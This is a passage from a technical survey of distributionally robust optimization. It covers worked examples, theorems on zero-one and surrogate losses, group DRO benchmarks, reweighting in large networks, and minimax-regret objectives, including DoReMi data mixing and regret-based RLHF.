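Suppose a dataset has two groups, with 80 percent of the examples in group 1 and 20 percent in group 2. A simple rule predicts the label correctly for 90 percent of group 1 but only 40 percent of group 2. A limited model must either follow the rule for both groups or reverse it for both. A flexible model can tell the groups apart, so it follows the rule in group 1 and reverses it in group 2. The table shows how accurate each choice is as the share of group 2 grows.

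| Share of group 2 | Limited model, rule | Limited model, reverse | Flexible model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (source) | 80% | 20% | 84% |
| 50% | 65% | 35% | 75% |
| 80% | 50% | 50% | 66% |
| 90% | 45% | 55% | 63% |

On the source, the rule is right in $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.4 = 80$ percent of cases. The limited model can learn only the rule or its reverse. The two are equally accurate when group 2 makes up 80 percent of the data, and the reverse is more accurate at 90 percent. A limited model trained at 90 percent therefore learns the reverse, which is right only 20 percent of the time on the source, 60 points below the rule. It will beat the rule only on a target where group 2 makes up more than 80 percent of the data.

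The flexible model is also less accurate on the reweighted data, at 63 percent instead of 84. But given enough examples, it learns to make the same predictions from either distribution, so training on the hard one does not lower its accuracy on the source.

Robust training can produce a different model than training on a fixed reweighting. Suppose the adversary can set group 2's share anywhere up to 90 percent, and the limited model uses log loss and must give the rule's answer the same probability for everyone. As with the coin, the hardest distribution is an even split, where the rule is right half the time. This happens when group 2's share is 80 percent. The robust model then gives each label a probability of one half, and guessing between them is right 50 percent of the time on the source, 30 points below the rule. If the adversary can raise the share only to 50 percent, the robust model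 gives the rule's answer a probability of 0.65. It is less confident than an ERM model, but it still follows the rule and keeps its 80 percent accuracy.

### Noise and limited capacity

A flexible model's errors help separate the error caused by noise from the error caused by a limited model's lack of capacity. When group 2 makes up 90 percent of the data, the limited model's lowest possible error is 45 percent, and the flexible model's error is 37 percent. So 37 points of the limited model's error come from noise, and the other 8 come from its limited capacity. On the source distribution, 16 points come from noise and 4 from limited capacity. With real data, the error of a refitted flexible model is only an upper bound on the noise.

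Measuring how much accuracy is lost by training on the hard distribution requires scoring the refitted model on unweighted source data as well as on the reweighted data. Neither figure above measures that loss. Suppose instead that the rule is right for 60 percent of group 2. The labels in that group are as noisy as before, and a flexible model still scores 63 percent when the group makes up 90 percent of the data. But the rule is now the best option in both groups, so the limited model learns it from the reweighted data and scores 84 percent on the source. A flexible model's refit score is the same in both versions of the example, but the limited model loses 60 points in the first version and none in the second.

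Regression has a similar case in which robust training does not lower accuracy with enough data. Duchi and Namkoong consider outcomes that equal a linear function of the inputs plus noise, where the noise is symmetric and has a single peak at every input. For any threshold, the true coefficients then minimize the probability that the error exceeds it. They are therefore optimal for every f-divergence and every radius, and also for ordinary least squares. Both methods converge to the same model, though the robust estimate may need more data to reach the same precision. In the two-group example, by contrast, the limited model has no setting that is best for both groups.

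### Counting errors gives the same ranking

An f-divergence adversary can reweight single examples, whereas the adversary in the two-group example had to reweight whole groups. Because of this, if the loss just counts errors, the classifier with the lowest worst-case error is also the one with the lowest ordinary error, as Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) proved in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*

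The reason is that zero-one loss takes only two values. Every error has a loss of 1 and every correct prediction has a loss of 0, so the adversary can only move weight from correct predictions to errors. Because $f$ is convex, the cheapest way to do this is to treat all errors alike and all correct predictions alike. The result depends on the classifier only through its ordinary error rate $e$. With the formulas for the worst-case loss, the worst-case error is

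$$\text{Total variation: } \min\{1,\ e + \rho\} \qquad\qquad \text{Chi-squared: } e + \sqrt{\rho\, e(1-e)} \ \text{ for } e \le \frac{1}{1+\rho}, \text{ and } 1 \text{ above that}$$

Both expressions rise with $e$ until they reach 1. The general theorem covers any f-divergence set and any two classifiers $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$. If the worst-case error of $\theta_1$ is below 1, then

$$\text{worst-case error of } \theta_1 < \text{worst-case error of } \theta_2 \iff \text{ordinary error of } \theta_1 < \text{ordinary error of } \theta_2$$

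Models A and B, from the example that introduced DRO, show that the model the robust objective selects depends on how the adversary can reweight the data. If their losses are read as error rates, A has an ordinary error of 19 percent and B has 22 percent. When the adversary could only raise the minority's share to 30 percent, the robust objective selected B. An adversary that can reweight single examples within a total-variation radius of 0.20 adds 20 points to each model's error, which brings A to 39 percent and B to 42 percent. The robust objective then selects A, as ERM does.

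The theorem holds for any model class, and for the training sample as well as the population, if the loss is zero-one loss, the adversary can weight each example separately, and the worst-case error is below 1. Hu and colleagues note that the result fails if examples in a group must share a weight. The third condition is needed because classifiers whose worst-case error reaches 1 are tied. The robust digit classifier has a chi-squared radius of 100, in the scaling without the factor of one half. At that radius, every classifier with an ordinary error above about 1 percent has a worst-case error of 1.

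This affects how people choose settings such as regularization strength. The setting with the lowest worst-case error on validation data is also the one with the lowest ordinary error, so choosing by worst-case error does not reward robustness. The method that Duchi and Namkoong suggest avoids this problem by comparing average losses on validation sets that differ from one another.

### Training losses can trade accuracy away

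Zero-one loss is flat almost everywhere and gives no gradient, so training uses log loss or a similar surrogate instead. A second theorem by Hu and colleagues shows that this substitution does no harm if the model can represent any function and training uses the true distribution. For a differentiable $f$ and the common surrogates, the robust model makes the most accurate predictions for the training distribution on every input to which the adversary gives weight. This extends the earlier result that, if the model can fit the probability at every input, a KL adversary never changes which label is more common.

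For the more restricted model classes used in practice, Hu and colleagues prove that a stationary point of robust training is also a stationary point of ERM with a steeper loss. The steeper loss's gradient is the original loss's gradient multiplied by a factor that never decreases as the loss rises. The result holds because the adversary's weights depend only on the losses, so weighting an example is the same as steepening its loss.

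For KL and log loss, the steeper loss has a simple form. Let $m$ be the model's score for an example, with a positive sign if the prediction is right and a negative sign if it is wrong. The log loss is $\log(1 + e^{-m})$, and a KL adversary with a fixed multiplier $\lambda$ weights the example by

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\log(1+e^{-m})}{\lambda}\right) = (1 + e^{-m})^{1/\lambda}$$

At $\lambda = 1$, minimizing the robust objective is the same as minimizing the average of $e^{-m}$, the exponential loss. If a model is badly wrong about an example, with $m = -5$, the log loss on that example is about 5 but the exponential loss is about 148, so a few such examples can determine the whole model.

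A dataset with no noise shows how this can affect accuracy. Its one input takes three values, and the model is a logistic regression with a slope and an intercept. The last two columns give the model's predicted probability of label 1 under ERM and under KL-DRO with $\lambda = 1$.

| Input | Label | Share of the data | ERM | KL-DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40% | 45% | 52% |
| 1 | 1 | 58% | 66% | 54% |
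| 10 | 0 | 2% | Over 99.9% | 71% |

The ERM model classifies the first two rows correctly and misclassifies the third by a wide margin, so its accuracy is 98 percent. The robust model reduces the large loss on the third row by flattening the slope, but the slope is then too flat to separate the first two rows. The robust model therefore predicts label 1 for everyone, and its accuracy is 58 percent.

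This loss of 40 points takes very little reweighting. At the robust optimum, the KL divergence is only 0.007, and the third row's share has risen from 2 percent to 3.5 percent. The reweighted data can still be classified with few errors. A linear classifier with a cutoff between 0 and 1 would get 96.5 percent of them right, and a decision tree with two cutoffs would get all of them right. Accuracy falls because log loss, unlike zero-one loss, depends on how wrong the model is, and a linear model can't reduce its loss on the third row without increasing its loss on the first.

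Hu and colleagues compared DRO with ERM using linear classifiers on eight datasets, with a KL-divergence radius of 0.5 and results averaged over 50 random splits. DRO had a higher ordinary error on all eight. The increase was below 2 points on most of them. On handwritten digits, for example, the error rose from 10.0 to 11.5 percent. But on satellite images it rose from 25.2 to 30.8 percent.

DRO did not reliably make up for this with better tail performance. When the test data could shift toward the classes a model found hardest, DRO still had the higher error on five of the eight datasets. The optimization had worked, because DRO had the lowest worst-case surrogate loss. But by the theorem on zero-one loss, the method with the higher ordinary error also has the higher worst-case error, so DRO was less robust than ERM by the measure that matters in classification.

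In regression, people often train and test with the same loss. When they do, a steeper loss can improve the worst-case test loss, but Hu and colleagues warn that it also makes the model very sensitive to outliers.

### Networks that fit every training example

At the other extreme of capacity, a large neural network can fit every training example, and reweighting then makes almost no difference. The network may still do badly on a rare group in the test data, but the training losses used by the adversary no longer show this.

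*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa et al., 2019) tested this with group DRO, which minimizes the loss on whichever of several known groups has the highest loss. One dataset, Waterbirds, places photographs of birds on land or water backgrounds, and only 56 of its 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land. In CelebA the task is to recognize blond hair, and the smallest group is blond men, with 1,387 of 162,770 training images. In MultiNLI the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The smallest group contains sentences that follow despite including a negation such as "never".

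The table gives test accuracy in percent. Standard training ran until the networks fitted almost every training example. Training for the other rows used either a penalty on large parameters at least a thousand times the usual strength, or far fewer passes over the data.

| Dataset | Training | ERM, average | Group DRO, average | ERM, worst group | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
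| Waterbirds | Standard | 97.3 | 97.4 | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| Waterbirds | Strong penalty | 95.7 | 96.6 | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 93.8 | 93.2 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | Standard | 94.8 | 94.7 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| CelebA | Strong penalty | 95.8 | 93.5 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| CelebA | Early stopping | 94.6 | 91.8 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | Standard | 82.5 | 82.0 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| MultiNLI | Early stopping | 82.8 | 81.4 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

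Under standard training, group DRO did not change worst-group accuracy on CelebA and barely changed it on MultiNLI. But on Waterbirds it raised worst-group accuracy by 17 points, even though the networks trained with and without group DRO both had 100 percent training accuracy.

Regularization makes the methods differ again because the network can no longer fit everything. With the strong penalty, ERM's training accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group falls to 35.7 percent, while group DRO's stays at 97.5 percent. The limited model in the two-group example faced a similar tradeoff between groups. Here, though, a somewhat limited network can still recognize both common and rare birds quite well, so improving accuracy on the rare groups lowers it only slightly on the common ones.

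Comparing group DRO and ERM under the same regularization exaggerates group DRO's gain, because the regularization itself hurts ERM's worst group. A fairer comparison is between group DRO with the strong penalty and ERM with standard training. In that comparison, group DRO's worst-group accuracy is 24.6 points higher on Waterbirds and 45.6 points higher on CelebA, while its average accuracy is 0.7 and 1.3 points lower, respectively. Sagawa and colleagues also gave group DRO each training example's group label, an advantage that a divergence adversary lacks.

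#### Why the weights stop mattering

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, explain the failure under standard training. They study every method that repeatedly assigns weights to the training examples and takes a step to lower the weighted loss, which includes ERM, fixed weights and most forms of DRO. For a linear model with squared loss, a step of size $\gamma$ is

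$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \gamma \sum_{i=1}^n q_i^{(t)} \big(\theta^{(t)} \cdot x_i - y_i\big)\, x_i$$

However the examples are weighted, each training step adds a multiple of each input to a linear model's parameters. If there are more parameters than examples and the inputs are linearly independent, only one reachable setting of the parameters fits every label. For instance, suppose the inputs $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$ have labels 1 and 2, and the parameters start at zero. Training that fits both examples must end at $(1,2,0)$. Giving the first example nine times the weight of the second makes the first parameter reach 1 sooner, but training still ends at the same point.

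Zhai and colleagues illustrated the result by training a linear model on six images, five of the digit 0 and one of the digit 1. The model converged to the same parameters under ERM, fixed group weights and group DRO.

Their proof also covers very wide, fully connected networks with squared loss, provided the example weights converge and none of them approaches zero. As training continues, the difference between the reweighted network's predictions and an ERM network's shrinks toward a limit that is smaller for wider networks. The condition on the weights does not always hold under DRO. With a fixed radius, multiplying every loss by the same factor leaves the worst-case weights unchanged, so they need not become equal as the losses shrink. DRO with chi-squared divergence or total variation can also give some examples zero weight.

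Classification with log loss needs a separate argument, because no model minimizes the loss when the data are perfectly separable. Zhai and colleagues prove that a linear model's parameters then grow without limit, but their direction approaches that of the classifier with the largest margin, the one whose boundary is farthest from the closest training example. The weights on the training examples don't affect which classifier this is.

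A short calculation shows why. When $m$ is large, the log loss is close to $e^{-m}$, and giving an example a weight of $w$ turns this into

$$w\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m - \log w)}$$

A weight of 10 is therefore equivalent to reducing the score by 2.3, which makes little difference once scores reach the hundreds. The paper describes an alternative loss whose tail falls like $1/m^{\alpha}$, so that a weight of $w$ is equivalent to dividing the score by $w^{1/\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 3$, a weight of 8 is equivalent to halving the score, however large it is. The paper cites work showing that the final linear classifier then does depend on the weights.

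The conclusion also holds under mild regularization. If a wide network trained with regularization and squared loss still reaches a training loss below $\varepsilon$, its predictions differ from those of unregularized ERM by at most a multiple of $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, plus a term that shrinks to zero as width grows. This agrees with the results on CelebA, where group DRO helped only after regularization had lowered training accuracy.

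Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are idealized and that they assume very long training. Their theorems don't apply when training stops early, or when the data is so noisy that training never brings the loss near zero.

A more recent study suggests that these exceptions matter for tables. In *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, Kim, Jo and Chae (2026) adapted TabPFN to five tabular datasets with ERM and with group DRO, using groups they estimated by clustering. TabPFN is a network pretrained on synthetic tables that predicts new labels from a set of labeled examples. Training all 53 million parameters gave an average worst-group accuracy of 48.0 percent with ERM and 69.0 percent with group DRO. They kept the version of each group-DRO model that did best on the worst estimated group in validation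 data, which works like early stopping. Reweighting can therefore change a large network a great deal if training stops before the losses vanish.

### Measured trade-offs

The best results for divergence-based DRO come from linear models. Duchi and Namkoong used chi-squared DRO with absolute error as the loss to predict crime rates in 2,118 communities from 122 attributes. The robust model's median error was similar to or slightly higher than that of regularized ERM, but its largest errors were much smaller. As the radius grew, the median error rose slowly and the maximum fell. They trained and tested with the same loss, so there was no gap between a surrogate loss and the error they measured.

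In another experiment, Duchi and Namkoong trained linear classifiers to recognize 120 dog breeds, counting a prediction as correct if the true breed was among the five highest-scoring ones. Compared with ERM, DRO raised both accuracy on the hardest breed, from 3 to 17 percent, and overall accuracy, from 28 to 38 percent. They suspect that a moderate radius acted as useful regularization, so it is hard to attribute the gain to robustness. Accuracy on the breeds where ERM did worst improved up to a radius of 10 and then declined. They attribute the decline to an overly conservative worst case.

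On tabular data, the main competitor to DRO is a tree-based model rather than the same model trained with ERM. *Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2022) compared 17 types of model on eight datasets, with more than 340,000 configurations. It measured overall accuracy and accuracy in the worst of four groups defined by two attributes, such as race and sex. On three of the four largest datasets, XGBoost was significantly better on both measures than chi-squared DRO and group DRO. No robust or fairness method had significantly better worst-group accuracy than the tree-based models on any dataset.

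Tuning the trees also took far less computing time. On the largest dataset, 12,000 XGBoost configurations took one day on a single processor, while 3,250 runs of chi-squared DRO took 58 days of GPU time.

Gardner and colleagues ran DRO only with neural networks, because DRO methods require a model trained by gradient descent. Each comparison therefore changes both the model class and the objective, so the study does not show that the robust objective caused the difference. The result fits the WhyShift finding that model class matters more than the ambiguity set.

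Gardner and colleagues also found that choosing DRO models by their average loss on the worst part of the data led to significantly lower worst-group accuracy than choosing them by ordinary accuracy. The selection criterion made little difference for trees. The robust networks could have a low worst-case loss and still make many errors, as in the three-row example.

#### Income prediction in three states

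Kim and colleagues also report results for predicting income from census records in Arizona, Massachusetts and Michigan. They form four groups by combining an attribute with the label. Their mean accuracy gives each group equal weight, so it can differ from the share of people whose income a model predicts correctly. The first two columns of figures average three settings in which training and test data come from the same state, and the last two average three transfers from one state to another.

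| Method | Same state, mean | Same state, worst group | New state, mean | New state, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared DRO | 75.88 | 64.97 | 73.36 | 60.92 |
| KL-DRO | 76.67 | 65.03 | 74.76 | 61.23 |
| Ordinary neural network | 77.90 | 63.74 | 77.17 | 62.63 |
| XGBoost | 79.13 | 66.05 | 78.15 | 64.33 |

Within a state, chi-squared DRO lowered mean accuracy by 2 points relative to the ordinary network and raised worst-group accuracy by 1.2 points. That gain is smaller than chi-squared DRO's typical variation between training runs, which was 2.75 points. XGBoost had higher mean and worst-group accuracy than either. In a new state, where robustness should be most useful, DRO was less accurate than the ordinary network even in the worst group.

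Differences in tuning could explain part of the gap between DRO and the ordinary network, because Kim and colleagues copied the DRO figures from a 2025 paper by Tong and colleagues but ran the other two methods themselves.

They ran one test that changes only the chi-squared radius. They use the same pretrained TabPFN throughout and train a small component that controls how much the network attends to each labeled example. The table converts their radii to the scaling without the factor of one half. The census columns average all six settings.

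| Chi-squared radius | Five datasets, mean | Five datasets, worst group | Census income, mean | Census income, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ERM) | 73.34 | 47.34 | 78.73 | 65.26 |
| 0.89 | 73.16 | 47.19 | 78.02 | 63.27 |
| 4.5 | 69.65 | 37.75 | 76.93 | 59.40 |
| 32 | 69.49 | 37.21 | 76.96 | 59.55 |
| 162 | 69.43 | 37.14 | 77.15 | 60.08 |

Every robust setting was worse than ERM on both measures. At a radius of 4.5, worst-group accuracy on the five datasets fell by almost 10 points, and larger radii changed it little. Because the model class was fixed, the losses must come from the reweighting or from how well the model was trained under it. A smaller effective sample may have contributed, since a radius of 4.5 can reduce it to 18 percent of the data and a radius of 162 to less than 1 percent.

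Random labels cannot fully explain the poor worst-group results. When Kim and colleagues trained the same component with group DRO and estimated groups, average worst-group accuracy on the five datasets was 72.57 percent and mean accuracy was 79.31 percent. The network predicted those groups' labels much better than it did after chi-squared training.

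## Does scoring models by regret stop unfittable distributions from dominating?

Scoring by regret stops a distribution from dominating training merely because every model does badly on it, since regret excludes the loss that no model in the class could avoid. But when distributions require different predictions, lowering regret on one can still raise it on another. If the ambiguity set is large enough, this conflict still makes the model's predictions uninformative.

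### Calibrated DRO and minimax regret

Słowik and Bottou subtract a constant $r_P$ from the loss on each distribution $P$, which gives the calibrated DRO problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{P \in \mathcal{Q}}\ \big\{ L_P(\theta) - r_P \big\}$$

If every constant is zero, this is ordinary DRO. If each $r_P$ is the lowest loss achievable on $P$, the quantity in braces is regret. The paper's example is a group whose photographs come from bad cameras. Every model has a high loss on that group, so ordinary DRO trains for that group alone. It makes small gains there, while performance on all the other groups falls until it is about as bad as on that group.

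Their theorem linking DRO solutions to mixtures of the distributions also holds when constants $r_P$ are subtracted from the losses. They also prove a converse: any local minimum $\theta^*$ of the loss on a mixture is a local minimum of calibrated DRO with $r_P = L_P(\theta^*)$. These constants make every score zero at $\theta^*$. A nearby model with a score below zero on every distribution would have a lower loss on the mixture, so $\theta^*$ would not be a local minimum. Even the ERM model therefore solves a calibrated DRO problem, with its own losses as the constants. Since the theorems don't single out a particular model, the result depends on how the constants are chosen.

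Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, always use the lowest achievable loss:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{P \in \mathcal{Q}}\ \Big\{ L_P(\theta) - \min_{\theta'} L_P(\theta') \Big\}$$

They illustrate the difference with two distributions and two candidate estimates of the mean, 0.3 and 0.6, under squared loss. The first distribution always produces 0.1. The second is a fair coin that produces 0 or 1, and its variance adds 0.25 to the loss of any estimate. Both estimates do worse on the coin, where 0.3 has a loss of 0.29 and 0.6 has a loss of 0.26, so DRO selects 0.6. On the constant distribution, their losses are 0.04 and 0.25. Relative to the better estimate on each distribution, the worst regret is 0.03 for 0.3 and 0.21 for 0.6, so minimizing it selects 0.3.

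The regret guarantee assumes losses between 0 and 1 and a finite list of distributions, each of which gives any example at most $B$ times its weight in the source. With high probability, the trained model's regret on every distribution is at most the smallest worst-case regret of any model in the class, plus a term of order $B/\sqrt{n}$. If one model is nearly the best for all the distributions, the trained model's loss on each is close to that model's loss. The corresponding guarantee for DRO bounds the loss on each distribution only by the highest loss across the list, even for a target with little noise.

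For squared loss and a convex model class, the extra term shrinks like $B/n$ when one model is best everywhere, so halving it takes twice as much data instead of four times as much. Agarwal and Zhang also construct a case that meets the same technical conditions, but where DRO's worst-case loss approaches its minimum no faster than about $1/\sqrt{n}$.

Their algorithm first fits a separate model to each distribution to find the lowest loss a model can reach on it. It then alternates between fitting a model to a mixture of the distributions and increasing the share of those on which that model has high regret. As a result, the share of a distribution with high loss but no regret shrinks.

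### The coin with regret

In the coin example, 80 percent of the source labels are 1 and the inputs are uninformative. Suppose the share of ones in use could be anywhere from 50 to 80 percent. Under log loss, a forecast $q$ has this regret when the true share is $p$:

$$p\log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

This is the KL divergence between the true share and the forecast. It is convex in $p$, so it is highest at one end of the range. Moving the forecast toward one end lowers the regret there and raises it at the other, so the best forecast makes the two equal. For a range from $a$ to $b$, with $H$ the Shannon entropy, that forecast satisfies

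$$\log\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{H(a)-H(b)}{b-a}$$

Here the right side is $(0.693-0.500)/0.3 = 0.642$, which gives a forecast of about 0.655.

| Objective | Forecast of label 1 | Regret at 80% ones | Regret at 50% ones | Loss at 50% ones | Accuracy at 80% ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.80 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.92 | 80% |
| Lowest worst regret | 0.655 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.74 | 80% |
| Lowest worst loss (DRO) | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.69 | 50% |

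The regret forecast keeps the source accuracy of 80 percent because it still gives label 1 the highest probability. Its worst-case loss is 0.05 higher than DRO's. Some regret remains because no single forecast is optimal at both ends of the range.

The range from 50 to 80 percent leaves out distributions that are easier to predict than the source. A total-variation ball around the source includes them, and they affect the regret solution.

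| Total-variation radius | Possible share of ones | DRO forecast | Regret forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 70–90% | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| 0.2 | 60–100% | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| 0.3 | 50–100% | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 30–100% | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 | 0–100% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

At a radius of 0.3, DRO forecasts 0.5, which favors neither label, while the regret forecast equals the ERM forecast. At 0.2, the regret forecast is more confident than ERM's because the set includes a distribution in which every label is one, and a cautious forecast has high regret on it. At 0.8, the set contains both the all-ones and all-zeros distributions. A model fitted to either would have zero loss, so regret equals loss on both, and the regret forecast is 0.5, the same as DRO's.

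Regret removes the influence of distributions that no model can fit, but a large divergence ball also contains distributions that some model fits by learning the noise. An adversary that can reweight single examples can build one by putting all the weight on examples with flipped labels. A model that predicts the opposite of the usual rule fits these examples perfectly, so the best achievable loss is zero. Subtracting it does not protect a model that has learned the usual rule.

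#### When DRO chooses better

Agarwal and Zhang also give an example in which DRO arguably selects the better model. The table uses 0.51 for a loss they set slightly above 0.5.

| Model | Loss on first distribution | Loss on second distribution | Worst loss | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Minimizing worst regret selects model 2, while DRO selects model 3. Compared with model 3, model 2 has a loss that is 0.01 lower on the first distribution and 0.5 higher on the second. The problem comes from model 1, which fits the first distribution perfectly but is useless on the second. Regret on the first distribution is measured against model 1, and neither of the other models comes close to its performance there. The paper suggests that overfitting could produce such cases in practice.

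### Early uses in language modeling

Some kinds of text are harder to predict than others, so language modeling was a natural place to try regret. Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, trained a model against the worst mixture of topics. As a baseline for each topic, they subtracted the loss of a simple model that predicts each word from the one before it. The simple model is far from the best possible, but the baselines can all be off by the same amount without changing which topic is worst.

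They mixed 500,000 sentences from Yelp reviews with varying amounts of newswire, clustered the sentences into ten topics, and tested on reviews alone. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average log loss per word, so lower is better. Ordinary training gave a perplexity of 32 when all the training data were reviews and 43 when only 10 percent were. On that 10 percent mixture, the robust method lowered perplexity by 5.5 points. It also lowered perplexity by 4 points on TripAdvisor hotel reviews, which weren't in the training data.

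Without the baselines, the model concentrated almost entirely on newswire, which is less predictable than reviews, and did worse on reviews when they were rare. Removing the topics did more damage, raising perplexity above 80, because the adversary could then select garbled sentences that match no real target. The gain depended on both restricting the adversary and changing the score.

In *DoReMi*, Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023) used a similar score to decide how much of each kind of text to include in pretraining data. They first trained a 280-million-parameter reference model on the default mixture of the Pile, a dataset with 22 domains such as Wikipedia, GitHub and web pages. They then trained a second model of the same size with group DRO, scoring each domain by excess loss, which is the second model's loss minus the reference model's. Finally, they averaged the domain weights over that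 second run and used the averages to select data for an 8-billion-parameter model trained in the ordinary way.

The large model averaged 6.5 percentage points higher accuracy on five question-answering and word-prediction tasks than with the default mixture. It reached the default model's final accuracy in 75,000 steps instead of 200,000, and its perplexity was lower in all 22 domains. Training the two small models took 8 percent as much computation as training the large one. The gains were smaller when Xie and colleagues scored domains only by the second model's loss, which favors the hardest text, or only by how low the reference model's loss was, which favors the easiest.

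DoReMi is evidence that excess loss can identify useful data, but not that training with it produces a good robust model. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained with group DRO was worse than an ordinary model in every domain, although the domain weights it produced still helped when used to train a new model. Those weights also changed with the size of the small models used to compute them. At 280 million parameters, most of the weight went to one collection of web text, while at 1 billion a different collection gained the most.

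The converse theorem may explain why the weights, rather than the model, were useful. If the reference model has the lowest loss on its own mixture, no model of the same kind can beat it in every domain, so its worst excess loss of zero is already the lowest possible. The averaged weights probably reflect which domains the second model was slow to learn rather than the solution to the robust problem.

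### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent work applies regret mostly to Wasserstein sets, in which the adversary moves examples instead of reweighting them. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization* (Fiechtner and Blanchet, 2025) considers a newsvendor who buys newspapers at 0.1 and sells them at 2, with demand averaging 100 and a standard deviation of 10. ERM orders 116.60 newspapers and DRO orders 111.54. The ERM order earns more under most of the normal demand distributions in the set, and by a much larger margin than the DRO order does under the others. The DRO order is smaller because it is chosen to protect against low demand, even though running out of newspapers is expensive here.

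They also show that minimizing worst-case regret often gives a solution close to the ERM solution. When the loss is smooth and ERM has a unique solution, a small radius moves the DRO solution away from it in proportion to the radius, while the regret solution's shift shrinks faster than the radius. For strictly convex quadratic losses and the usual Wasserstein distances of order 2 or more, the ERM solution minimizes worst-case regret at every radius.

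Critics object that regret objectives can make decisions bolder as uncertainty grows. The coin forecast becomes bolder when the radius rises from 0.1 to 0.2. Fiechtner and Blanchet reply that boldness is appropriate when missed gains exceed possible losses, and that the same objective becomes cautious when the payoffs are reversed.

*Regret-Optimal Wasserstein-Robust Linear Regression* (2026) compares the two objectives in theory and proves lower bounds on the regret that DRO can have on a target. The bounds hold for every minimizer of the DRO objective, so a better rule for choosing among tied solutions would not remove them.

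The clearest recent experiment concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a language model to give responses that a reward model scores highly. The reward model only estimates human preferences, and its scores can keep rising after the responses start getting worse. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, let an adversary change the estimated rewards within a budget. DRO maximizes the lowest reward the language model could receive under these changes. Their method instead minimizes the largest gap between the language model's reward and the reward of the best policy under the same changes.

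For a given prompt, the adversary can maximize regret by using its whole budget on one response with a high estimated reward that the language model rarely gives. Training therefore adds a bonus for such responses. On a reward measure held out from training, the regret method peaked at 1.43, compared with 1.27 for GRPO and 1.20 for PPO, two standard training algorithms, and 0.79 for DRO. With a very large budget, the theoretical solution chooses uniformly among all responses, much as the coin forecast falls to 0.5.

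This result supports using regret over DRO when the rewards are uncertain. It is weaker evidence for using regret on reweighted census records, where the adversary changes the data and finding the best model for each reweighting is much harder.

### Estimating the lowest achievable loss

With a few known groups, scoring by regret requires training one extra model per group. In *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023) train these models alongside the shared one and use their current losses to estimate the lowest loss achievable on each group. They tested linear classifiers on six synthetic groups, with 5 to 30 percent of labels flipped, and on six groups defined by race and gender in census data. Their method reduced the worst regret on the synthetic groups to 0.05 in 255 seconds, while Agarwal and Zhang's approach took 1,470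 seconds. On the census data, their method reached 0.03 in 20 seconds, compared with 142 seconds for Agarwal and Zhang's.

When there are many groups, Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing every group with one shared reference model, such as the model with the lowest average loss across groups. This has the same difficulty as DoReMi's reference. If the reference comes from the same class as the model in training, any other model's average excess loss is at least zero, so its worst excess loss is too. The reference has zero excess loss on every group, so it already solves the problem, and it is simply the ERM solution with equal weight on each group.

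A divergence ball contains infinitely many distributions, so fitting a model to each is impossible. Agarwal and Zhang give a partial way around this for a set in which no example's weight can grow by more than a factor of $B$. The worst regret of a model $\theta$ is then

$$\max_{\theta'}\ \mathrm{CVaR}_{1/B}\big(\ell(\theta) - \ell(\theta')\big)$$

For a fixed rival model $\theta'$, one takes the difference between the two models' losses on each example and averages the largest $1/B$ share of these differences. That step is easy, but finding the rival that maximizes this average is generally not a concave problem, even when the loss is convex. A search may therefore stop at a poor rival and underestimate the regret. The dual for ordinary DRO doesn't have this problem.

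Fiechtner and Blanchet prove that for Wasserstein sets, just computing the worst-case regret of one decision is NP-hard for some simple piecewise-linear losses, although DRO is tractable for the same losses. They propose a convex approximation that stayed close to the exact answer in the inventory and portfolio problems small enough to check.

#### The choice of model class

Suppose the best linear model has a loss of 0.69 on some group, no better than guessing, while boosted trees reach 0.20. If regret is measured against the best linear model, a linear model that guesses has no regret, so training ignores the group even though its labels follow a pattern. Measured against the trees, the same model has a regret of 0.49 that no linear model can reduce, so the group can dominate training as a noisy group does under DRO. The benchmark should therefore come from the same model class as the model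 being trained, and the refit test is then needed to check whether that class is too limited.

If the benchmark is the training loss of a large network that has memorized its data, the value subtracted from each group's loss is close to zero, so regret is nearly equal to loss. Held-out data give a better estimate of the lowest achievable loss, but the estimate is noisy for small groups.

Theoretical guarantees are also weaker for small groups. *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle* (2026) compares a model's loss on each group with that of the best model for that group, but multiplies the gap by the group's share of the population. If the largest such product is 0.002, average regret is at most 0.02 within a group that makes up 10 percent of the population and at most 0.2 within one that makes up 1 percent.

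### Groups that are hard because of missing data

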